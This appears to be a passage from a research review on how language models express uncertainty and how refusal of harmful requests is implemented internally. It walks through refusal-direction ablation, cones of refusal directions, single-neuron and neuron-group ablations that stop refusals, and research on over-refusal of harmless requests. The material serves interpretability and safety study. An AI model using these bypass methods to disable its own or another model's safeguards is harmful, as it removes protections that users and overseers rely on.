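Ji and colleagues tested whether the wording matched the model's actual uncertainty. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and calculated the entropy across the groups, which is called semantic entropy. The correlation between semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty averaged only about 0.3 in the three small models and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B. When the researchers classed each measure as high or low, the two ratings differed on 36% to 42% of questions in the small models and on 17% in the large one.

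Part of this mismatch comes from using semantic entropy to measure uncertainty. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times sounds as uncertain as possible, but its semantic entropy is zero because the replies all mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 43% of the questions in PopQA, and there the correlation was only 0.05. But many wrong answers had high semantic entropy and no hedge, and these are real failures to express doubt.

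The researchers then steered the models towards uncertainty whenever a detector predicted a hallucination. They steered more strongly the further semantic entropy exceeded verbal uncertainty. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions, before and after steering. In the figures from before steering, they counted every wrong answer as confident, because hedged wrong answers were rare.

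| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Correct answers fell by only 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, but much of the improvement came from abstention. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points, and wrong answers that gained a hedge accounted for only 3.4 of those points. In Qwen2.5 7B, hedged answers accounted for most of the reduction. The direction therefore seems to mix hedging with abstention, which is unsurprising because the scoring method treated "I don't know" as the most uncertain answer.

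Random vectors of comparable strength also reduced confident wrong answers. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of such answers fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the verbal uncertainty direction. The direction had a clearer advantage on the other two question sets. On NQ-Open, which consists of real search queries, the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the direction.

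### How a model arrives at a number

A model could work out its stated confidence when a user asks for it, or it could form a judgement while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these two possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. The request ended in a colon, and the model produced its rating at that colon.

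Information about confidence seems to collect at the line break, before any request for a rating, and move to the colon later. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect appearing in earlier layers. When the researchers blocked attention from the colon to the question and the answer, only about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. This suggests that the model doesn't work out the rating on request, because the colon would then need information from both.

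The stored information is about confidence, not just the answer's content. When the researchers replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a low-confidence question, the rating of a high-confidence answer fell. Swapping activity between two high-confidence questions did not lower the rating. But with a longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the tokens in between.

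The stored judgement also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while activity at the line break explained 38%. This helps explain how a model can state a confidence that its token probabilities don't support.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that inflate a model's stated confidence. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, focusing on cases where the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence and became less confident when the researchers replaced it with the right one. They measured the average logit of high numbers, such as 90, minus that of low numbers, such as 20.

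In Qwen, the components that most affected this difference were mainly MLP layers in the last third of the network. In Llama they included two attention heads, L14H3 and L13H18, along with several MLPs. Removing the connections in this circuit eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Steering ten of Qwen's components away from high confidence reduced the calibration error on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11.

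The circuit seems to respond to whether the answer is the one the model chose, and it hardly responds to whether the answer is right. Replacing Qwen's wrong answer with the correct one lowered the measure by 8.5, and replacing it with a different wrong answer of the same type lowered it by 7.7. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related bias in behaviour. The models they tested were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's turn. The difference was 16 percentage points on average when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", and 27 when it was measured by ratings in words.

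This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding of a rich internal judgement, but both can be true. Gemma's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, while Zhao and colleagues studied much smaller models and deliberately selected failures. A model could store an informative judgement and also have components that push most ratings upwards.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) offers some support for this. Miao and Ungar trained two probes on models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, one to predict how often the model gets a question right and another to predict the confidence it states. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. Moving Mistral 7B's activity along a stated-confidence direction changed its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%. Directions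 from base models also worked in their chat versions, so post-training probably changed how the models use an existing signal instead of creating a new one. Directions at right angles can still carry related information, though, because activity along both may rise and fall together.

### Whether hedging is a form of inhibition

A model might hedge because some mechanism suppresses confident wording, or because a signal of uncertainty promotes words like "perhaps". Suppression would more plausibly act on a direct opening such as "It's", which competes with "I think", than on the answer itself, since "I think it's Sydney" still contains "Sydney". Entropy neurons could bring the probabilities of the two openings closer together, but they could hardly reverse their order.

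As with steering for familiarity, Ji and colleagues' steering results don't show whether their direction promotes hedges, suppresses assertive openings, or does both. Zhao and colleagues measured a difference between logits, which can't separate the two effects either. They chose this measure to avoid mistaking general damage to the model for lower confidence.

Huang and colleagues followed confident wrong answers through the layers of Mistral 7B by converting the residual stream after each layer into token scores. The wrong answer's lead stayed near zero for most of the network and grew to more than 4 logits in the last 15% of layers. The right answer ended up far down the ranking, and they call this suppression. But a token also ranks low if nothing promotes it, and they didn't identify a component that pushes the right answer down.

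The clearest evidence of promotion comes from a case where the model could answer correctly. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when given no persona or told it was a graduate student. The attribution graph suggests that "preschool student" activated features for young children and then for role-playing as a child, which strengthened the "I don't know" response.

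A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also contributed. It was active for the graduate student too, so it wasn't enough on its own to make Haiku say it didn't know. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler answered, and activating it there made "I don't know" more likely. Haiku's "I don't know" therefore depended on the persona and how hard the problem seemed, and didn't mean that Haiku lacked the answer.

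This is still only one prompt, and Haiku abstained rather than giving a hedged answer. The persona could also have worked partly by weakening whatever normally suppresses Haiku's default "can't answer" features. An attribution graph can easily miss this effect, and the note doesn't test for it.

None of these studies shows whether a model hedges by promoting hedge words or by suppressing the flat answer. To find out, researchers could take questions that a model answers flatly under one prompt and with a hedge under another, and compare which features are active just before the first word of the answer. If removing the uncertainty features restored the flat answer, that would show that the hedge depends on them, but not which of the two effects produces it. Researchers would then need to block the features' effect on the hedge words and their effect on the flat opening separately, and see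 which removes the hedge.

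## From recognising harm to refusing

Researchers understand refusal of harmful requests better than they understand hedging, and most of the evidence suggests that refusal works by promotion rather than suppression. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent a particular danger strengthen features for refusing, which raise the logit of the word that opens a refusal.

### A refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

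Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku refuses because mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas, but it will advertise either product alone. To detect the danger, the model therefore has to combine the two words with information it has learned about chemistry. Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I apologize", so the researchers built an attribution graph that traces the causes of that first word.

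The main path in the graph has four steps:

1. Features for words such as "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals.
2. The danger features, together with features that respond to a conversation between a user and an assistant, activate "harmful request" features.
3. The "harmful request" features activate features for the assistant refusing.
4. The refusal features activate features that raise the logit of "I".

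Every link in this chain is positive, so more activity at one step produces more at the next. The boundaries between the last three groups are not sharp, and the researchers drew them by hand. The graph for a plain question about making a bomb has a similar structure. The word "bomb" activates features for weapons, which combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for dangerous weapon requests, which lead to the general features for harmful requests and refusals.

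In the graph for bleach and ammonia, the assistant and refusal features also inhibit features for warning the user, which normally keeps Haiku from opening with a warning. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that post-training created this inhibition by strongly rewarding the standard apology. The inhibition affects whether Haiku responds with an apology or a warning, but it doesn't explain why Haiku avoids writing the advertisement.

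The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time.

| Features suppressed | Haiku's response |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement, then adds a warning |
| Harmful request | Writes something closer to a public safety notice |
| Conversation between user and assistant | Opens with a warning instead of an apology |

Suppressing the danger features weakened both the refusal chain and the warning features, so Haiku complied. The warning came later because the researchers had intervened only on the prompt, and the advertisement Haiku wrote mentioned both chemicals again. When they suppressed the "harmful request" features instead, the danger features stayed active and still shaped the reply. In the last test, the refusal features became weaker and stopped inhibiting the warning. As in the other Haiku experiments, these interventions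 were stronger than simply removing the features.

To see whether the chain extends beyond cleaning products, Lindsey and colleagues used the transcoder's weights to estimate how features affect each other across many prompts. They found that features for assassination, blackmail and criminals feed into a general "harmful request" feature. Such specific features mostly respond to a dangerous subject in any kind of text, whereas the general ones typically respond when a user asks for something harmful. They also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. These features were strongly connected to each other but formed several loose groups, which suggests something more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

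### The same chain in two open models

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar chain in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request, and treated those that appeared in all seven as refusal features. The rest seemed to represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs.

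They then suppressed the harm features and measured how this affected the refusal features and how far it lowered the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. For comparison, they also suppressed random sets of features.

| Model | Features suppressed | Suppression rate of refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
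| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The harm features seem to affect refusal mainly through the refusal features, at least in Llama. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features but held the refusal features at their original values, Llama still mostly refused. Suppressing the refusal features while holding the harm features fixed had a much larger effect.

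This is good evidence that harm features promote refusal, but the search was not designed to find inhibition. It covered only the ten features in each layer most closely aligned with a direction associated with refusal. A feature that favours answering would probably point the other way, so the search would have excluded it. Harm features could also suppress such features without this experiment detecting it.

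### The refusal direction

The direction that guided their search comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who proposed that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal. To find it, they ran a chat model on a set of harmful requests *H* and a set of harmless ones *S*. They recorded the residual stream *x* at one layer and one token position near the end of the prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

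*r* = (1/|*H*|) Σ *x*(*p*) over *p* in *H* − (1/|*S*|) Σ *x*(*p*) over *p* in *S*

Here |*H*| and |*S*| are the numbers of requests in each set. If the residual stream had only two entries, averaging (6, 3) on harmful requests and (2, 3) on harmless ones, the refusal direction would be (4, 0). The second entry is 0 because its average is the same for both sets.

The researchers intervened in two ways. To remove the direction, they subtracted whatever part of the residual stream lay along it, at every layer and position:

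*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. In the example, this turns (6, 3) into (0, 3). To add the direction, they added *r* to the residual stream at a single layer.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction can therefore cause a refusal, and most refusals of harmful requests depend on it. These results don't establish that harmful requests switch on a refusal signal that is otherwise off, because another explanation fits them equally well.

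### What a difference between averages leaves open

Harmful requests may raise the level along the refusal direction, or the level may be high by default and harmless requests may lower it, much as familiar names switch off Haiku's "can't answer" features. The table gives made-up levels for both cases, assuming the model refuses whenever the level is above 4.

| | Before any request | Harmless request | Harmful request |
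|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests raise the level | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless requests lower the level | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The difference between the two averages is 4 in both cases. Removing the direction sets every level to 0, which stops refusals in both. Adding 4 on a harmless request raises the level to 6, which causes a refusal in both. None of the original measurements or interventions can distinguish the two cases.

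Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that there is no reason to assume a level of 0 along the direction means the refusal signal is absent. A model's activity is often far from zero, and the usual level of a behaviour isn't necessarily "none", so a reference point is needed to say how much of the behaviour is present. Removing the direction is less informative because 0 may not mean absence.

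They propose replacing the level along the direction with a chosen one instead of with zero:

*x*′ = *x* − proj(*x*) + proj(*m*) + α*r*

Here *m* is the average activity on harmless requests, and proj(·) is the part of a vector that lies along *r*. Every prompt gets the average harmless level (2 with the made-up numbers above) when α is 0, and the average harmful level (6) when α is 1.

The choice of reference point can make a large difference. When Marshall and colleagues removed the direction from a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, the model produced nonsense. When they instead moved the level to the average for harmless prompts, it wrote coherent text and stopped refusing. In Llama 3 8B, their method also controlled refusal more consistently than adding the direction, because adding a fixed amount doesn't adjust for the prompt's starting level. Control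 still wasn't perfect, and settings slightly below 0 and above 1 worked best.

This method doesn't show which kind of request departs from the default either. Marshall and colleagues treat refusing as the behaviour and answering as its absence, but they point out that the same analysis would work the other way round. Measuring the level in a conversation that doesn't yet contain a request would help to show which is the default.

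Haiku's features are better evidence here, because a transcoder feature can be fully off. A specific danger turns on the harm features, as positive detection requires. But the training method may favour this description, because it rewards the transcoder for using few active features. Most text isn't a harmful request, so a feature for "harmful" would be active less often than one for "harmless". The transcoder might therefore show a "harmful" feature turning on when the change in the model is that a "harmless" signal has turned off.

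### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The harmful requests used to calculate the average difference are also usually the ones the model refuses, so the resulting direction could represent the model's assessment of the request, its tendency to refuse, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests the model accepts and harmless ones it refuses.

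They examined the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn and prepare for the reply. They had noticed that removing those markers could make a model stop refusing a request, so the markers seemed important to refusal.

Zhao and colleagues collected the model's activity at each position for harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it accepted. The two kinds of request formed separate clusters. The researchers then checked which cluster was closer to the activity for requests the model handled wrongly, either harmful ones it accepted or harmless ones it refused.

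| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepts it | Closer to the harmful requests | Closer to the accepted requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses it | Closer to the harmless requests | Closer to the refused requests |

Activity at the end of the instruction therefore reflects how harmful the request is, while activity at the end of the prompt reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Taking the difference between average activity at each position gives a harmfulness direction at the first and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

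Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions do different things. The researchers therefore designed a test in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different answers. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

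For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

The bomb request is more informative than the cake question. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly", but it had the opposite effect. The direction probably promotes words that typically begin a refusal, including "No". For the same reason, the answer to the cake question is weak evidence that the model still judged the request harmless. "No" could be a sincere answer, a refusal, or just a word the direction promotes. Letting the model describe its assessment in its own words would be a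 better test.

These results fit the feature chain in Haiku. Strengthening the harmfulness signal leads to refusal, whereas strengthening the refusal signal doesn't seem to make the model judge a request harmful. The order of the positions fits too, because the model processes the end of the instruction before the markers that follow it. *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and presents a fine-tuning method to couple them so that one is less likely to change without the other.

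The model's refusals of harmless requests are harder to explain. If the model's activity at the end of the instruction resembles its activity for other harmless requests, a strong harm signal at that position can't have triggered the refusal. Either another cue triggered it, or the harm signal arose later in the prompt.

Reading harmfulness at the last token of the instruction has another weakness, because that token may be a full stop in one prompt and a word in another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that this token explained the readings along a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. The readings still contained other information, since after correction for the final token, prompts' scores had an average correlation of 0.74 between models trained in the same way. Studies that use this position therefore need harmful and harmless instructions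 with matching endings.

### Several directions that control refusal

Removing a single direction can stop refusals even if the model has other ways to produce them. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for additional directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages, to adjust a vector until it met two conditions. Adding more of the vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing responses to harmless ones.

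The trained directions controlled refusal about as well as the original ones or better, with fewer side effects. Removing the original direction from Qwen2.5 14B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 67.9. The average difference between harmful and harmless requests therefore seems to include information unrelated to refusing.

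Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of effective directions. They looked for several vectors *b*₁ to *b*ₙ at right angles to each other, such that every combination of the form

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with no λ below zero

also controlled refusal. Such a region is called a cone. With two vectors, it contains both of them and every direction in between. The researchers tested 256 random directions from each cone and found effective cones with up to five dimensions in all three families. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions became much worse, especially in small models. Larger models may support bigger cones simply because their residual streams have more dimensions.

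A cone doesn't necessarily mean that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them when processing the residual stream. Removing one such direction from Gemma 2 2B weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore looked for directions that met a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if removing either one does not change how strongly the model's activity points along the other, at any of the layers they checked. They found several such directions that still controlled refusal, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once stopped more refusals, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original direction. Removing several average-difference directions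 from different layers did not produce the same improvement.

If several independent mechanisms support a refusal and their effects add up, removing one direction can still stop the refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the total support for refusing is at least 5, and three mechanisms each contribute 2. The total is 6, and removing any one of them lowers it to 4, so the model no longer refuses. If each contributed 3, the model would still refuse after losing one but not after losing two. Stopping a refusal by removing one mechanism therefore doesn't mean that the others are absent or unimportant.

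It is uncertain how many refusal mechanisms Gemma has. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions to produce the same example responses, which they had generated by intervening on the original refusal direction. This could have led the search towards variations of one mechanism. Optimisation may also find directions that the model rarely uses. The researchers partly addressed this by showing that adversarial suffixes, strings of text added to a prompt, could weaken one of the independent directions. The input can therefore affect that direction, but this doesn't establish how much the direction contributes to an ordinary refusal.

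### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a user leaves out necessary information, asks for something the model can't do, or treats it as though it had a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B. Six concerned safety, content policy or professional advice, two concerned the model's limitations, and two concerned incomplete or unanswerable questions. The last consisted of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that models wrongly refuse.

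For each category, the researchers calculated a direction by taking the difference between the averages for 32 requests of that kind and 32 ordinary ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for limitations and unclear questions.

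However, the directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them. They chose 200 test prompts, half of which called for a refusal, so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of each kind. Adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma raised refusals to at least 92% on both kinds. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. The one for requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human, the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and several safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

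The similarity in refusal rates is partly a ceiling effect, since directions can hardly differ once the model refuses almost everything. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings and found that refusals of appropriate and inappropriate requests still rose together. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception. It did not increase the rates in Qwen, leaving them at 50% and 47%, and it raised them only to 65% and 70% in Llama.

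Removing the general safety direction largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds. The models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human, so these refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

In another test, the researchers removed each direction and counted how many refusals this reversed, using the same pool of prompts from all the categories each time. The bottom row is for a direction calculated from a mixture of all eleven categories.

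| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.0% | 17.6% | 1.3% |
| Wrongly refused harmless requests | 4.0% | 32.9% | 73.5% |
| Mixture of all eleven | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common core. This could explain both the moderate similarity between directions and the success of the mixture. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a specific part of equal length, with all the parts at right angles to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Removing one category's direction during a refusal of another kind leaves half of the shared part. Removing the average of all eleven directions eliminates nearly all of the shared part, because the specific parts mostly average out.

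This explanation doesn't fully explain why the general safety direction reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the mixed pool, when removing it reportedly made most safety refusals disappear. The evidence for a shared core is therefore stronger than the evidence for what any one direction does.

Sparse autoencoders gave separate evidence, in both Gemma and Llama, that refusals across categories share a core. For each category, the researchers selected the ten features whose activity best distinguished refused requests from ordinary ones. A small group of features, including some for harmful requests and prohibited content, recurred across categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few. Adding the selected features increased refusals, whereas random sets had much weaker effects.

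Some shared features seemed to respond to harm in one category and to the model's limitations in another, so a shared feature could mean "decline this request" more than "this request is harmful". Joad and colleagues examined only the token immediately before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activity tracks the decision to refuse. Different kinds of refusal might share this last stage but begin with different detectors earlier in the prompt.

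### How far refusal fits positive detection

Refusals of plainly harmful requests mostly pass the tests for positive detection. As far as its attribution graphs show, Haiku doesn't have to switch off a default refusal to write an advertisement for bleach or ammonia alone. The two together activate features for danger, and suppressing those features makes Haiku comply. Results from Gemma and Llama also support the view that the model recognises harm first and then refuses.

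Haiku's "can't answer" features work the other way round, since they are on by default and recognising a name turns them off. If Haiku doesn't recognise a name, it therefore declines to answer. But if it doesn't recognise a danger, it complies, because refusal depends on the model noticing that something is wrong.

The evidence that refusal starts with detecting harm is weaker for other kinds of refusal. Models can refuse harmless requests even when their activations at the end of the instruction don't represent the request as harmful, and they still refuse some incomplete or impossible requests after the safety direction is removed. Some of these refusals may start from a default of declining, as abstention does in Haiku, but none of these experiments measured what the models do before a request arrives.

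Inhibition could also follow positive detection of harm, since the harm signal might suppress features that favour answering. Attribution graphs and the search by Yeo and colleagues could both easily miss this suppression.

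## Which parts produce refusal and what training adds

Finding the refusal direction doesn't show which heads and neurons produce it. If only a few do, refusal has a compact circuit, as name copying does in GPT-2 Small. Developers could monitor such a circuit closely, but damaging a few parts would disable it.

### Heads that can start a refusal

Early experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat seemed to point to a small circuit for refusal. Researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that differed only in the object, such as "Tell me how to make a pie". They ran the model on a harmless request while copying in activity from a harmful one. Copying the output of six attention heads at one token position made the model begin to refuse, and doubling that output made the refusals explicit.

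In the reverse experiment, the researchers suppressed the same six heads on harmful requests, and the model still refused. These heads can therefore cause a refusal, but the model has other ways to produce one.

### Layers that write the refusal direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) asked which layers build up the refusal direction in four open chat models. They treated each attention layer and each MLP layer as one component. For each model, they picked the point in the network where removing the direction from the residual stream had the largest effect. They then looked for a smaller set of earlier components where removing the direction from only their outputs would have nearly the same effect.

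| Model | Components in the set | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 (48.1%) | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 (28.2%) | 90.9% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 of 29 (37.9%) | 96.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 (28.6%) | 100.5% |

Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by less than 2 points in every model, so general damage doesn't explain the result. But these sets are far from a compact circuit, because each component is an entire attention layer with many heads or an MLP layer with thousands of neurons. Discarding components in a different order also produced somewhat different sets, which shared a core of 8 to 12 components.

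Intervening only on the components outside each set had a success rate of 1.6% in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi-4-Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen. Mistral and Qwen therefore seem to spread more of the refusal signal across other layers.

Attention layers made the largest individual contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two MLP layers in Qwen3-4B had negative ones. Siu and colleagues describe these two as writing against refusal, but the measure can't establish that, because it is a difference between averages. If a layer adds 1 along the refusal direction on harmful requests and 2 on harmless ones, its contribution to the difference is −1, yet removing its output weakens the refusal signal on a harmful request. This could explain why the intervention was about 10 percentage points less effective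 when the researchers left those two layers out.

The paper also reports that the signal occupies only about half of the residual stream's dimensions, but a random vector would be about as concentrated. In each model, 51% to 54% of the refusal direction's entries account for 95% of its squared length and most of its effect. In a random vector with normally distributed entries, the largest 55% would account for 95% of the squared length.

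### Single neurons

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that controlling one MLP neuron was enough to stop most refusals. They studied seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

These neurons seem to track harmful intent. On harmful requests they become active at the markers after the user's turn, but in one example the neuron stayed inactive there when a user asked where to find "a murder of crows". In Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron's activity flagged 95% of the harmful prompts in a standard test, and 85% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, flagged 83% of the harmful prompts, and 95% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

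But the experiment shows that the neuron can control refusal, not that refusal normally depends on it. The researchers forced the neuron's activation to a large value of the opposite sign instead of just switching it off, so it wrote a large vector against refusal, much as steering does. The simplest version of this intervention lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 8.8 points on average, although a version that adapted to each prompt avoided most of that loss.

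### Why removing one part may change nothing

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found no compact refusal circuit among the attention heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kwon switched off each of the model's 336 heads in turn, and the refusal rate never changed. The model's next-token logits did change, so the interventions were working.

This null result covers one small model and does not extend to MLP neurons or autoencoder features, which Kwon did not test. The measure was also insensitive because the model initially refused every harmful prompt. A head could have contributed to refusal even if removing it did not make the model comply with any of them.

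Redundancy could reconcile this result with the finding about six heads in Llama 2. One route may be enough to start a refusal, but other routes remain when it is blocked. Some parts of the model may also compensate for the blocked route, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found signs of such compensation in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Using 861 harmful prompts, they searched for sets of autoencoder features whose removal made the models comply. Of the features they found, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter.

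When the researchers removed only the active features and left the inactive ones in place, the number of prompts with which Llama complied fell from about 600 to 372, and for Gemma it fell from about 280 to 103. Removing an inactive feature should do nothing, so some of the inactive features must have become active once the others were gone and helped to restore the refusal. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features made Llama comply with no prompts and Gemma with five.

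When the researchers forced some of the dormant features on, Gemma described meditation as "potentially harmful", and at higher strengths it refused to discuss it. Llama's text became garbled, with a few stray uses of "no".

It is less clear that the dormant features are backup detectors of harm. In Llama, 74% of those the researchers examined became active after the ablation, nearly all on the marker that begins every text. Activity on this marker can't depend on the request, which comes after it, so these features must be reacting to the ablation. They could still contribute to refusal, since later positions can attend to the marker. In Gemma, the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens, so some may be backups. Which features are found also depends on the autoencoder, and Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data share only about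 30% of their features.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found redundancy by making models refuse more rather than less. They used two methods to estimate how much each row of a model's weights favours complying with harmful requests. A row is the set of weights that produces one entry of a layer's output, and setting it to zero turns that entry off.

Silencing the rows that either method ranked highest raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of hateful requests from 49% to over 80%, while it refused at most 8% of matched harmless ones. Silencing random rows in the same layers gave a refusal rate of only 27% on the hateful requests. Across four models, the two methods' top-ranked rows overlapped by just 3% to 6%, yet both sets increased refusals. The edits were not very precise, since they also raised Llama's refusals from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a harder test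 of harmless requests that sound suspicious.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant. Their experiment more directly shows that many parts of the model support compliance, and that losing any of several groups of these parts makes the model more likely to refuse. For one method, 78% of the top rows in Llama were in MLP layers, which Kwon's test of attention heads did not cover.

### What fine-tuning adds

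*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions to see where refusal comes from. Its method, contrastive neuron attribution, measures how much each MLP neuron's average activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts. It selects the 0.1% with the largest differences, leaving out neurons that are highly active on almost any text. The researchers then set the selected neurons' activity to zero. The table shows how many of 100 harmful prompts the tuned models refused.

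| Tuned model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% | 18% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 8% | 90% |

The paper describes this as a fall of more than 50% in every model, but the fall was smaller in two of the eight. Still, these results help explain Kwon's results. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept refusing when it lost any one attention head, but it mostly stopped when it lost a group of MLP neurons. The groups are small only as a share of all neurons, since 0.1% of the neurons in the 70-billion-parameter Llama is more than 2,000.

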